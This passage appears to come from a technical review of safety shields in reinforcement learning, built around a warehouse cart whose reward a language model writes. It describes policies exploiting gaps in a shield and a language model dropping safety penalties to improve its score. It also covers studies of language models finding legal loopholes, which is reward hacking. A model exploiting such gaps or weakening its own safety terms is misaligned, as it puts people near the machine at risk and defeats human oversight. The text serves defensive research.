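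### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym, using a simulated car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earned more reward for driving fast along a circle inside the wall.

They used two approximate filters, both based on a learned fallback policy and a learned estimate of safety. The *value-based* filter relies on the estimate and overrides any action rated as unsafe. The *rollout-based* filter is a predictive filter that simulates up to 100 steps ahead and allows an action only if the fallback policy could then bring the car almost to a stop without a violation. Because a stationary car is safe in these tasks, this check is valid even when the learned parts are imperfect.

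Behind each filter, the researchers trained a policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards some randomness to encourage exploration. They compared the results with SAC alone and with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), using five random seeds for each method. The violations are the totals after 100,000 training steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle:

| Method | Violations on Goal | Violations on Circle | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
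|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout-based filter | None | None | Level with SAC alone | Highest |
| SAC with value-based filter | Some, but fewer than SAC alone or CPO | Some, but fewer than SAC alone or CPO | Level with SAC alone | Below the rollout-based filter |
| SAC alone | Second most | Most | Level with both filters | Below the rollout-based filter |
| CPO | Most | Second most | Much lower; level after longer training | Very little; similar to the value-based filter after longer training |

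The rollout-based filter also sped up learning on Circle. High speed along the circle brings the car close to the wall, so an unfiltered car wastes much of its training on crashes. On Goal, the direct path often avoids the obstacles, and the filter made less difference to learning speed.

These are good results for filtering, but the comparison with CPO overstates its advantage. The fallback policy was trained for 2 million steps, at least 13 times as many as the task policies, and the step counts and violation totals leave out this training. CPO had to learn about the walls and pillars from scratch. The zero violations also depend on accurate simulation. The rollout-based filter predicts what the car will do, and here the car was simulated. A filter for a real cart would have to predict the behaviour of real brakes, floors and people.

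Comparison with SAC alone is a weaker test of the optimality claim than it appears. SAC's training episodes ended at the first violation, and the car lost all future reward, so training without the filter also strongly encouraged safe driving. Filtering did not reduce performance relative to SAC alone, but the experiments did not measure the best possible safe return.

Both tasks also used the benchmark's own rewards, which describe the tasks well. *FAITH* comes closer to testing a bad reward in a small experiment where an object moves along a line and must stay within 1 unit of the centre. The reward is highest 2 units from the centre, so the agent earns most by breaking the rule. The best safe controller, which the researchers could calculate exactly, scored −219.37. *FAITH* averaged −220.64 over three seeds and never broke the rule from any starting state where safety was possible. The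 system's state was only position and speed, so its safe set was far easier to learn than one for a cart among moving people.

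## How a policy behaves after training under a shield

A perfect shield keeps the cart safe whatever its policy proposes, and Oh and colleagues proved that, under the conditions already described, training behind such a shield need not reduce long-run reward. Both results concern the actions the cart carries out, so the policy's proposals can still be reckless, which matters if someone later removes the shield. Bad proposals are also a problem with the shield on, because a cart that needs constant correction moves badly.

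### Reliance, chattering and objective mismatch

*Reliance* means that the policy never learns to avoid what the shield blocks, because blocked requests cost it nothing in training.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) describe *chattering*, in which a controller repeatedly tries to violate a constraint and the filter repeatedly stops it, making the motion jerky and inefficient. For example, a cart following a worker down an aisle might speed up, brake when the shield intervenes, and speed up again as soon as the gap widens.

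*Objective mismatch* means that the reward favours behaviour the shield forbids. Suppose the language model's reward subtracts a point for every metre the cart lags behind a timetable that assumes a constant 2 metres per second. When the cart is behind a worker, the shield limits it to 1 metre per second, so it falls another metre behind every second and the penalty keeps growing. More training won't fix this, because the reward really does favour going faster.

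Objective mismatch can cause chattering, but so can adding a shield to a policy that never trained with one. A policy can also rely heavily on its shield and still move fairly smoothly.

| Effect | Source of the problem | How engineers can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Unsafe proposals have no bad consequences in training | Run the policy in simulation with the shield off |
| Chattering | The policy and the shield keep reversing each other's commands | Measure how sharply the commands change with the shield on |
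| Objective mismatch | The task reward | Look for corrections that persist late in training, then check what the reward favours there |

### What happens when the shield comes off

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested agents' reliance on a shield in a two-player version of the game Snake. The shield calculated how likely each move was to lead to a collision within the next few moves, and blocked the riskier ones. Some agents trained with an *informed shield*, which also subtracted 100 points for every move it blocked. The table shows the results for an agent whose reward encouraged it to cut off its opponent, a risky way to win. Each trained policy played 1,000 games with a strict shield and 1,000 without one.

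| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield (1% risk threshold) | 698 | 906 |
| Strict informed shield (1%) | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive informed shield (50%) | 741 | 925 |

Without the shield, the agent that had trained unshielded won most often. Penalising blocked moves helped the other agents, but they still won less often. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this penalty is harder to learn from because an informed shield penalises a move that might lead to a collision later, whereas an unshielded agent loses points for the collision itself. The penalty worked better for a more cautious agent that mainly collected apples. Training that agent under the strict informed shield considerably reduced its collisions in unshielded play.

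With the shield on, the four policies did about equally well, so training with it didn't clearly help this agent in the end. It did help a simpler learning agent, which won 96 of 100 shielded games after training with the shield, compared with 54 after training without it.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight. They set the position limits 5% tighter than the path, so the task contained an objective mismatch. Their filtered training used the filter to correct unsafe commands, started each episode in a safe state, and subtracted α times the squared size of each correction from the reward. The highest possible return was 250, and each row averages five training runs.

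| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Jerkiness with filter | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, best violation penalty | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
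| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

At α = 1, the policy earned the highest return with the filter and was almost useless without it. At α = 10, the return was the same either way, but this does not make the filter safe to remove, because every method violated the constraints without it. Larger penalties reduced the violations but did not eliminate them.

A policy can come to rely almost entirely on the safety filter it was trained with. In one test from *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), three agents had to move among four obstacles. A policy trained with a standard algorithm and a filter collided in 98.3% of episodes after the researchers removed the filter.

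### A blocked reach

Humanoid robots often learn to copy a reference motion, which an obstacle may block. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot reaching forward along a path that passed through a protected zone around a basketball. A safety filter pushed the hand back, which increased the tracking error, and the policy responded by reaching forward again. With a policy trained without the filter, the robot thrashed so violently that operators had to stop it in 5 of 10 trials.

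Training with the filter on was not enough to fix this in simulation. One policy broke the distance limits 23.75% of the time after training without the filter and 19.31% after training with it. Violations were possible with the filter on because it relaxes constraints it can't satisfy and its model of the robot isn't exact. Because of the action aliasing that Markgraf and colleagues described, the reward also did little to discourage the policy from pushing deeper into the forbidden zone.

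Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, varied how much the task reward conflicted with a fallback controller. Their system balanced a pole on a small cart, and the fallback controller took over near the limits and steered the cart back to the centre of its track. The task reward's target position was the centre, 0.1 metres away or 0.2 metres away. For the two off-centre targets, the fallback controller intervened less often at first, but the frequency levelled off after about 20,000 steps. The learning algorithm's estimates of future reward became unstable at about the same time, and learning stalled.

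Cao and colleagues replaced the sudden takeover with a gradual one:

executed action = (1 − λ) × policy's action + λ × safe action

The weight λ is 0 well inside the safe region and rises to 1 at its boundary. In four simulated tasks, this method had no violations, and on a difficult drone task it averaged a return of 740.8, compared with 17.5 for the sudden takeover. However, it needs a trusted safe controller, and it is not a perfect filter because it changes some actions that were already safe. Training on the task reward also determines how late the blending starts. As the target moved away from the centre, the system learned to intervene less at the same distance from the boundary. A language model that writes the reward therefore has some influence over the safety mechanism, although the safe controller still takes over fully at the boundary.

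### Penalising corrections

In the drone experiments, raising the correction penalty α from 0.1 to 100 cut jerkiness by about two thirds and made the policy rely far less on the filter. The return with the filter was highest at α = 1 and about 5% lower at α = 100, but returns varied enough between runs and starting points that these differences are uncertain. On a real drone, the best training setup with a filter gave a 20% higher return than training with neither a filter nor a penalty.

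A penalty on the size of the filter's correction can fail to reflect how far the filter relaxed the constraint. The cart's barrier function limits its acceleration to h/v − 1, where h is the spare distance and v the speed. Suppose the cart is moving at 2 metres per second when someone steps out 3 metres ahead, a case the filter had not allowed for. The formula requires braking at 1.25 metres per second squared, but the brakes can manage only 1, so the filter brakes fully and relaxes the constraint by the missing 0.25. If the person steps out 2.5 metres ahead, the formula requires 1.5 and the filter relaxes the constraint by 0.5. If the policy proposed holding its speed in both cases, the correction is 1 each time, so the penalty is the same although the shortfall has doubled.

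Mohnot and colleagues therefore added two more penalties, one on the amount of relaxation and one on proposals that break the constraint before the filter corrects them. In their simpler tests, the correction penalty gave most of the benefit and the penalty on proposals gave some more. Penalising relaxation added little, so the problem may matter less in practice than the argument suggests, at least for obstacles the robot can get around with small adjustments.

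### Does a correction penalty put safety back into the reward?

A correction penalty resembles the safety penalty that the separate shield was meant to replace. It is a term in the training objective, and its effect depends on its size relative to the task reward. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that when a method adds task and safety terms together, the right weight varies between problems and is sensitive to training details. If a language model multiplied the drone's task reward by ten, a penalty weight of 10 would act roughly like a weight of 1, and the policy would probably become much more reliant on its filter. *FAITH* avoids this problem by leaving safety terms out of the task reward.

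The case against this view rests on a difference between the two penalties. A penalty on violations has to outweigh whatever the agent gains by breaking the rule. With a perfect filter φ, a blocked action gains nothing. If the policy proposes an unsafe action u in state s, it earns

r(s, φ(s, u)) − α‖u − φ(s, u)‖²

If it proposes the corrected action itself, the filter leaves that action alone and the policy earns

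r(s, φ(s, u))

The cart moves the same way in both cases, so the second score is higher for any α above zero. Raising the delivery reward from 10 points to 50 increases both scores equally, so it can't make the unsafe proposal worthwhile. The size of α still matters in practice, because imperfect training can easily miss a weak signal.

The second argument is stronger as long as the shield stays on. If the language model deleted the penalty, the cart would move more jerkily and rely more on the shield, but the shield would still stop the same actions. If the warehouse plans to remove the shield, the penalty helps keep people safe, so every earlier objection to safety terms in a reward applies to it. In either case, engineers can calculate the penalty in the shield's code, where the language model can't edit it.

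### Fading the shield out

Some engineers want to remove the shield eventually because it is slow or too cautious. Carr, Junges and colleagues tried this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), using six small grid worlds where the agent couldn't see everything around it. They trained the agent with a shield for 1,000 episodes, then either switched the shield off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually to zero. During gradual removal, the agent sometimes experienced the consequences of an unsafe action and could learn from them.

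| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

These figures are averages over the six worlds, with 5,000 episodes in each. Removing the shield gradually worked far better than switching it off suddenly, but the agent learned by committing 27 violations and still committed a few afterwards. That may be acceptable in simulation, or where the shield guarded only against minor damage, but it does not satisfy the cart's rule, which allows no violations.

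*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* instead trains the policy to imitate a controller that uses a safety filter. The resulting policies had no collisions without a filter in the setting they were trained for. When the researchers increased the number of agents from 3 to 16, collisions occurred in 2% to 13% of episodes. A shield calculates the danger of each new situation, but a policy that has copied the shield may not act safely in crowds unlike those in its training.

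### Telling the policy what the filter did

A policy can adapt to its filter more easily if it knows what the filter changed. Mohnot and colleagues gave the policy its previous command as the robot actually executed it, along with a history of recent corrections. They also gave it a short description of the nearest constraint, including which changes of action would move the robot away from danger. They tested these additions on two existing motion-copying policies, TWIST2 and SONIC, with the filter on:

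| Further training | TWIST2: time in violation | TWIST2: tracking error | SONIC: time in violation | SONIC: tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without filter | 23.75% | 4.08 cm | 20.45% | 7.11 cm |
| With filter | 19.31% | 3.77 cm | 14.20% | 12.63 cm |
| With filter and penalties | 15.48% | 5.45 cm | 13.38% | 13.57 cm |
| With filter and added information | 5.01% | 3.54 cm | 12.40% | 12.53 cm |
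| With all of these | 1.71% | 4.33 cm | 11.27% | 13.07 cm |

For both policies, information reduced violations more than penalties did, and it left the task reward unchanged. That makes it the more attractive remedy when a language model writes the reward. On the real robot, the combined method also completed all ten reaches with each policy, but it raised SONIC's average tracking error from 5.45 to 12.17 centimetres.

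Engineers must also decide whether the learning algorithm should record the proposed action or the executed one. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) formally models the modification of actions, using a separate function that determines the probability of each executed action from the policy and the state. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), some algorithms that learn from the chosen action ignore the modification. One variant that learns from the executed action takes later modifications into account, and can learn to disable an off-switch. A cart trained with this variant might learn to prefer places where the shield rarely intervenes. If the shield is correct, the cart can safely go faster in these places.

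### Keeping the same filter in training and deployment

The simplest way to deal with a policy's reliance on its shield is never to remove the shield. *Turning Safety into Competence* does this with four-legged robots that race to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot loses if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers trained the shield first, then trained the task policy behind it without penalizing the policy when the shield corrected its actions. They kept the same shield for the matches.

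They compared this policy with four others that had learned safety and the task together, then gave those four the same filter only at deployment. In the symmetric game, adding the filter late raised their safety rates by 3 to 22 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. The policy trained with the filter won 76.5% of its games, while the best of the others won 56.0%. In a second game, where one robot attacked and the other defended, adding the filter late lowered the win rates of three of the four policies, one of them from 68.1% to 46.0%.

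This is strong evidence for training and deploying with the same filter, at least when an opponent can exploit hesitation. Even with the learned filter, however, about one game in ten included a safety violation. The operator also has to run the filter for as long as the robot is in use, and may have to retrain the policy if the filter changes.

When retraining is impractical, engineers can fit the filter to the policy instead. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that keeps a robot on the path its policy planned, so that the policy doesn't encounter situations missing from its training data. This raised task success by up to 68% compared with filters that react to each danger separately. With this kind of filter, the cart would slow down on its planned route rather than swerve off it.

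### When a language model revises the reward behind a shield

None of these experiments had a language model rewriting the reward, but they show what information such a model would be given. If a shield is on during training in a loop like Eureka's, the training summary given to the language model describes the combined behavior of the policy and the shield.

Without the shield, the loop in the earlier example preferred the reward with no speed penalty. With a perfect shield, the cart takes the slow route whether or not the reward includes the penalty, making 8 deliveries with no violations. The careless reward no longer has an advantage, but nothing in the summary would show that it is careless. The speed penalty would appear as zero throughout, and a language model could reasonably delete it as useless.

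In the drone study, a language model or person who saw only the violation rate, the usual measure of safety, would conclude that all four policies were equally well behaved. With the filter on, between 0.22% and 0.23% of training steps violated a constraint at every penalty weight. Without the filter, the same policies earned rewards ranging from 11.2 to 210.7.

Objective mismatch could get worse with each revision. Under the timetable reward, the summary would show a large penalty for lateness but not that the shield caused the delay. The obvious revision is to reward speed more heavily. That would produce more corrections without reducing lateness, and so prompt the same revision again. If the summary also listed the correction penalty as part of the reward, the model might cut that penalty to improve the score.

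Engineers can avoid much of this by recording the proposed and executed actions separately, reporting the number and size of corrections, and testing each policy in simulation with the shield off. The language model may then be able to detect that its reward conflicts with the shield. But corrections may fall either because the cart has learned to slow down near people or merely because it avoids the aisles where they work. The operators have to check its routes to find out which.

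## Optimisation against a shield that has gaps

Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter keeps an agent safe under any reward, but most real shields let some unsafe actions through. A *shield gap* is a situation where the shield permits an action its human authors would have wanted blocked.

The cart's shield has a gap if its designers assumed that people stand still. A cart moving at 2 metres per second then doesn't brake until a person is 3.5 metres away. Someone walking towards the cart at 1 metre per second covers another metre while it slows down, so it should start braking at 4.5 metres. If it waits until 3.5 metres, it is still moving at about 1.45 metres per second when the person comes within 2 metres, even under full braking.

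### Where gaps come from

| Cause | Example for the cart |
|---|---|
| A missing rule | The cart parks across a fire exit, because its only rule concerns speed near people |
| A wrong model of the world | The model has people standing still, and someone walks towards the cart |
| Faulty perception | The camera misses a worker in a dim aisle |
| A risk threshold or short horizon | The shield accepts a 1% risk at each doorway, or looks only a tenth of a second ahead |
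| A rule relaxed when no safe action exists | Someone steps out 2.5 metres ahead, too close for the cart to slow down in time |

A mistake in turning a written rule into code can also leave a rule missing or wrong.

Some shields can be built from a model of which events are possible, without their probabilities. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) build shields of this kind in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, and warn that the agent may still break its rule if the possible events in the model differ from those in the real world. If the model includes an event that never happens, the shield is only stricter than necessary, but if it omits one that can happen, such as a person starting to walk, the shield has a gap.

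They also split large shields into smaller ones to save computing time. For one grid of 401 states, computing the whole shield timed out, but computing it in parts took about 27 minutes. Every state has to belong to at least one part, or the guarantee fails. If a warehouse built a separate shield for each aisle and later added a loading bay, the cart would have no protection in the bay until someone extended the shield.

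When every available action is too risky, the system still has to do something. The humanoid robot's filter relaxed its constraints, and the MiniGridSafe shield allows the least risky actions. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) points out that judging each action against the safest one available gives no guarantee over a whole run, because even the safest action may be very dangerous. The paper instead applies the same risk limit to every action. This can produce *stuck states*, in which the shield permits nothing. In one of the paper's constructed examples, a permitted action almost certainly leads to such a state. A cart in a stuck state can stop and call an operator, but a car on a motorway can't safely stop.

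If someone steps out 2.5 metres ahead, full braking is still the best response, so the shield should not block it. The gap is that the shield had already let the cart approach the doorway at 2 metres per second.

### When training leads a policy into a gap

A shield can have a gap for years without anyone being hurt. The argument that training will make the cart exploit it has four premises:

1. The shield has a gap.
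2. The policy can reach it while the shield is running.
3. Using the gap earns more reward than the best behaviour that avoids it.
4. Training finds the behaviour that uses it.

Suppose the fast route runs through the dim aisle. Without a shield, the cart makes 12 deliveries an hour on this route and breaks the speed rule 3 times. With a perfect shield, it makes 7 deliveries and never breaks the rule. Now suppose the camera misses a fraction m of the people there, so the shield brakes only for the others. If the effects are proportional, the hourly figures are:

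deliveries: 7 + 5m

violations: 3m

The slow route allows 8 deliveries, so the fast route yields more only if m is above 0.2. If the camera misses 10% of people, the fast route yields 7.5 deliveries, so training favours the slow route and the cart doesn't exploit the gap. If the camera misses 40%, the fast route yields 9 deliveries and 1.2 violations an hour, and training favours the fast route.

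A machine-written reward can change this threshold. Suppose the language model adds a bonus for average speed, worth 8 points an hour more on the fast route than on the slow one. With a perfect shield, the fast route earns 78 points and the slow one 80, so the bonus makes no difference. With the faulty camera, the fast route wins when

10(7 + 5m) + 8 > 80

which is true for any m above 0.04. The same bonus is harmless behind a perfect shield and dangerous behind one that misses 5% of people.

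A gap in the shield can also lead to violations without earning the cart any extra reward. If the speed bonus were worth 12 points, the cart would choose the fast route even with a perfect shield. With a gap in the shield, it would commit violations whenever the camera missed someone, even though the misses had not affected its choice of route.

The reward can also influence whether training finds the gap. A bonus for visiting new aisles sends the cart into the dim one sooner. The reward doesn't change which situations the building, the cart and the shield make possible, and it can't create a gap in a shield that people fixed in advance. It can create one in a shield that learns from the policy's experience, because the reward influences where the agent goes and therefore where the shield has enough data to be accurate. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement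 Learning* (2026) keeps updating its shield with new data. This requires exploration both within and beyond the actions the shield currently allows, and the paper describes the resulting trade-off between safety and exploration.

The policy has no goal of defeating the shield, so training it is less dangerous than a deliberate attack. An attacker would look for any gap, whereas training doesn't reinforce the use of gaps that earn nothing, such as a camera fault in a storeroom the cart never needs to enter. But training does make behaviour that yields 9 deliveries instead of 8 more frequent, whether the extra delivery comes from better driving or from not stopping for a person the camera missed.

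Taking safety out of the task reward makes this problem worse, because nothing then discourages the cart from exploiting a gap. People can keep a penalty as a backup, in code that the language model can't edit. With the original penalty of 20 points per violation, the fast route would score

10(7 + 5m) − 20 × 3m = 70 − 10m

This is below the slow route's 80 points for every value of m, so exploiting the gap no longer earns more points. The backup fails if the language model raises the delivery reward to 50 points, because the fast route then scores higher whenever m exceeds about 0.26. The backup also works only if the simulator counts violations from people's true positions, since a count based on the shield's camera would miss the same people the shield does.

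### Choosing the best of 80 rewards

A search over many rewards gives a rare failure many chances to appear. Suppose each reward the language model writes has a 2% chance of producing a policy that uses the gap. One Eureka search tries 16 rewards in each of 5 rounds, or 80 in total. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one policy uses the gap is

1 − 0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 0.80

Eureka generated 400 candidate rewards for each task. With that many, the probability that at least one produces such a policy is above 99.9%. In a search of 80 candidates, the probability stays below 1% only if no more than about one reward in 8,000 produces such a policy.

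The search then selects by task score. If 79 policies make 8 deliveries an hour and one makes 9 by driving past people the camera misses, the search picks that one, and its score looks like an ordinary improvement.

The 80% figure is only an illustration, because the candidates aren't independent. One model writes all 16 rewards in a batch from the same prompt, so their outcomes tend to be correlated, which lowers the chance that at least one uses the gap. Revision has the opposite effect. On the same assumptions, the first batch has a 28% chance of containing a policy that uses the gap. If it does, the next 16 rewards are revisions of the one that produced that policy, and many of them will probably lead the cart into the same gap.

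The search can avoid this by rejecting any policy that commits a violation in simulation, again judged by people's true positions. But if simulated people always stand still, as they do in the shield's model, the search can't find the gap or reject policies that use it, and the cart would then encounter the gap by accident in the real warehouse.

### Risk that the shield permits

A shield with a risk threshold can allow violations even when all its calculations are right, as the 100 doorways showed: a 1% risk at each added up to a 63% chance of at least one violation. Scarbro and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the shield permits only actions with a risk of at most λ, the probability of a violation within n steps is at most

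1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

The proof assumes that the agent sees the true state, starts safely and never reaches a stuck state. The bound can't be improved in general, because in a two-state example the agent reaches it exactly by repeating an action whose risk equals the threshold. Making the shield look further ahead doesn't lower the bound, although it may help in a particular system. With λ at 10%, the strictest threshold in the experiments, the bound reaches 96% after 30 steps.

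How close a policy comes to the bound depends on the reward. Suppose a cautious cart passes through 100 doorways, 10 of them at full speed and the rest slowly enough to carry no risk. Its chance of at least one violation is about 10%. A reward for deliveries favours full speed wherever the shield allows it, so a well-trained cart may take all 100 doorways at full speed, which raises the chance of at least one violation to 63%. Testing the shield with the cautious cart would therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

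Risk budgets that cover the whole run, like those in RECREG and robust shielding, prevent this build-up.

### Error rates measured on ordinary behaviour

An error rate is an average over the situations in a test, and optimisation can change how often those situations occur. Suppose the camera misses 0.1% of people in most of the warehouse and 40% in the dim aisle. If 2% of the test images come from the dim aisle, the overall error rate is

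0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 40% ≈ 0.9%

The warehouse might well accept a camera with a correctly measured miss rate of 0.9%. But the delivery reward favours the dim aisle because the camera misses so many people there, and a cart that spends its whole shift in that aisle faces a miss rate of 40% with the same camera.

Scarbro and colleagues ran into this problem with a method designed for imperfect perception. *Conformal prediction* makes a classifier return a set of possible answers instead of one. The set is just large enough to contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield then permits only actions that are safe for every answer in the set. If the cart's camera couldn't tell whether a person was 3 or 5 metres away, the shield would act as though the distance were 3.

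The 95% holds only if the situations the agent meets in use come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Scarbro and colleagues initially collect that data from an unshielded agent that chooses actions at random. A shielded agent visits different situations, so they can't establish the safety guarantee they want. They suggest collecting new data with the shielded agent, recalibrating and repeating, but leave this for future work. With machine-written rewards, engineers might have to repeat the process for every new reward, because each one can lead the agent into different situations.

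The experiment used a small simulated robot in place of an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network estimated the robot's position and heading from camera images, choosing among 15 combinations. The conformal shield generally made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far than a shield that relied on a single estimate. Raising the required probability from 95% to 99% or 99.5% reduced failures further, but the larger sets of possible positions and headings often left no action that was safe for all of them, and the robot got stuck. At 95%, it got stuck less often and completed more runs than with the single-estimate shield.

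The researchers also calculated the results of always choosing the safest permitted action, choosing one at random, or always choosing the one that made failure most likely. The last is the most useful for machine-written rewards, because no reward can produce a policy that fails more often while the shield is in place. The calculation uses a separate perception error rate for each position and heading, so it allows for a policy that spends all its time where the camera is least accurate. It can't allow for conditions outside the model, such as poor light, and it would be much harder for a system with many more states.

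Learned safety filters can have a similar weakness. Many use a *safety critic*, a network that estimates how close an action will bring the robot to failure. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers often train the critic only on the actions of a cautious safety policy. For example, when a robot has to lift an open bag without spilling its contents, the safety policy may never grasp the bag. The critic therefore learns little about grasping, although it will have to judge the task policy's proposed grasps.

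The solution is to train the critic on actions from both policies and to make its estimates vary smoothly, because a critic trained on plain safe-or-failed labels may give little warning until the last moment. With both changes, a real robot arm completed its task safely in 80% of trials, compared with 38% when it used a filter that switched abruptly to the safety policy.

Training on both policies makes the filter less independent of the task. The proposed arrangement lets people build a filter without knowing the reward, but this critic needs examples from the policy it will supervise. If a language model writes 80 rewards, training on them produces up to 80 task policies, and a filter fitted to one may work poorly on the others.

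A temporary gap can also have lasting effects if the shield and the policy learn at the same time. Goodall and Belardinelli warn that a shield may wrongly let unsafe actions through early in training, and that the policy can then get stuck proposing them because they earned a high reward. RECREG addresses this by including safety in the policy's estimates of long-run value. This leaves the reward unchanged, but the task policy no longer learns from it alone.

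### Loopholes in written rules

None of these studies trained policies on rewards written by language models and measured how often they got past a fixed shield. An experiment could do this by putting a known gap in a shield, training some policies on rewards written by people and others on rewards written by language models, and counting how many in each group used the gap. Without such a test, the four premises support a warning but not an estimate of how often the problem will occur.

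Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, provide indirect evidence from a different setting. They trained language models in SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated environments with written rules on subjects such as airline tickets and drug patents. The model wrote a plan, and a separate language model worked out its consequences and scored them. After each round, the system turned every successful loophole into a new written rule, called a patch. Plans that broke a patch scored zero.

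In 32 of the environments, the rules were real regulations without their later amendments. Without being asked to look for loopholes, the model found 61.25% of those that the amendments had closed. One plan for cheap air travel included booking a ticket that connected through the traveller's real destination and skipping the last flight. The traveller would take only hand luggage, because a checked bag would continue to the final airport.

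These results don't show that training was responsible for most of the discoveries, because the same model without the extra training found 53.75% of the loopholes in an equal number of attempts. The loopholes were also publicly documented, so the model may have read about them. In the other 40 environments, where the researchers had planted the loopholes, other methods found more than training did. In the realistic versions, an evolutionary search over prompts found 52.39%, compared with 51.95% for training. In the fictional versions, repeated attempts by the untrained model found 60.60%, compared with 52.10% for training.

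The patches are more relevant to shields. Many model-written patches fixed the visible symptom but left the underlying loophole open, so later plans could follow the new wording and still exploit the same weakness. Training continued for 100 rounds in five environments. The drug-patent environment gained 58 constraints, and the model found 64 distinct loopholes there. However, the pass rate in the final round was 0% in four of the five environments, which suggests that the accumulated patches eventually blocked most of what the model proposed.

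Making the penalties up to 20 times as large delayed the first loophole, but the model still found most of the historical ones. The penalties applied to outcomes such as a suspended account, which a successful loophole often avoids. A backup penalty for the cart would have the same weakness if it counted only the violations that the shield's camera detected.

The comparison with a shield is loose, because SocioHack's rules are written in ordinary language and a language model judges whether a plan complies. The cart's shield calculates distances and speeds, so the cart can't get past a speed limit by rewording its plan. The comparison fits better for rules that are harder to express in numbers, such as "do not obstruct an exit".

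An engineer can make shallow patches to a numerical shield too. After an accident in the dim aisle, an engineer might limit the cart to 1 metre per second there. This would prevent the same accident, but the camera would still miss people wherever else the light was poor. Limiting the speed whenever the light was too dim for the camera would deal with the cause.

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, studied a shield built entirely from agents' past catastrophic actions. They argue that designers can't foresee every such action, so their shield records each one after an agent takes it and blocks it from then on in the same state. Agents can share this record, so all of them can learn from one accident. In a toy environment, agents with this shield made fewer catastrophic mistakes and earned more reward than agents trained with standard or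 safety-focused algorithms.

The method needs at least one accident for every entry on the list. It also assumes a limited number of distinct states. The cart's position and speed vary continuously, so it will almost never be in exactly the same state twice. A ban on holding full speed 3.4 metres from an approaching worker would not apply at 3.3 metres. A learned shield could generalise from one case to the other, but Shperberg and colleagues note that it might also block safe actions or allow an old mistake again. Someone also has to work out which action caused the accident. By the time the cart is too close to stop, the mistake may have happened several steps earlier.

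### Robust filters

The best answer to many of these problems is a filter that allows for a range of conditions. The cart's shield could brake at 4.9 metres to allow for people walking towards it, or at 6.5 metres for someone running at 3 metres per second. Each increase closes part of the gap but makes the cart slow down earlier for everyone, including people who are standing still.

In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, a shield that made worst-case assumptions worked well against the patrolling adversary, but it had an accurate model of a small grid.

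*Turning Safety into Competence* used a learned robust filter for its four-legged robots. The filter looks for actions that a learned critic rates as safe and picks the one closest to the policy's proposal. If it finds none, it uses a learned fallback policy. The filter made the robots much safer, but it still failed in about one game in ten, which would be unacceptable for a cart among people.

Engineers can look for the remaining gaps by deliberately optimising against the shield. They would leave the shield on, train a policy in simulation with a reward for breaking the rule, and fix any gaps the policy found. Liu and colleagues suggest testing proposed regulations in a similar way before they take effect. For the cart, this kind of training would give a better estimate of the danger than a test on ordinary deliveries, because the policy would learn to enter the dim aisle even if no current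 delivery reward favoured it.

Robust filters and deliberate attacks both depend on what people include in the model. Allowing for a higher walking speed doesn't protect a worker the camera can't see, and an attack in a simulator where everyone stands upright won't reveal that the shield doesn't account for people who are kneeling. Neither method will protect the fire exit if nobody has written a rule about it.

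## Constraints that a language model translates or writes

If engineers gave a language model a map of the warehouse and told it to keep people safe, it might well write the missing rule that the cart must not stop in front of a fire exit. But the model would then be writing part of the constraint set, which the proposed arrangement reserves for people.

### Where human specification ends

People can hand over a little of this work or nearly all of it.

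| Human specification ends with | The language model decides | Example for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| A formula and its terms | Nothing | G ¬(near ∧ fast), with code that defines "near" and "fast" |
| A sentence | What the sentence means in quantities the cart can measure | "Never exceed 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person" |
| A sentence and an instruction to be stricter | The meaning and the extra margin | The model writes 2.5 metres instead of 2 |
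| A general aim | Which rules follow from the aim in this particular place | "Do not harm people" leads to a rule about the fire exit |
| Examples of good and bad behaviour, or records of past runs | Which rules there should be | The model reads the records of a month's shifts and proposes rules |

The shields described so far mostly belong in the first row.

### Sentences turned into costs

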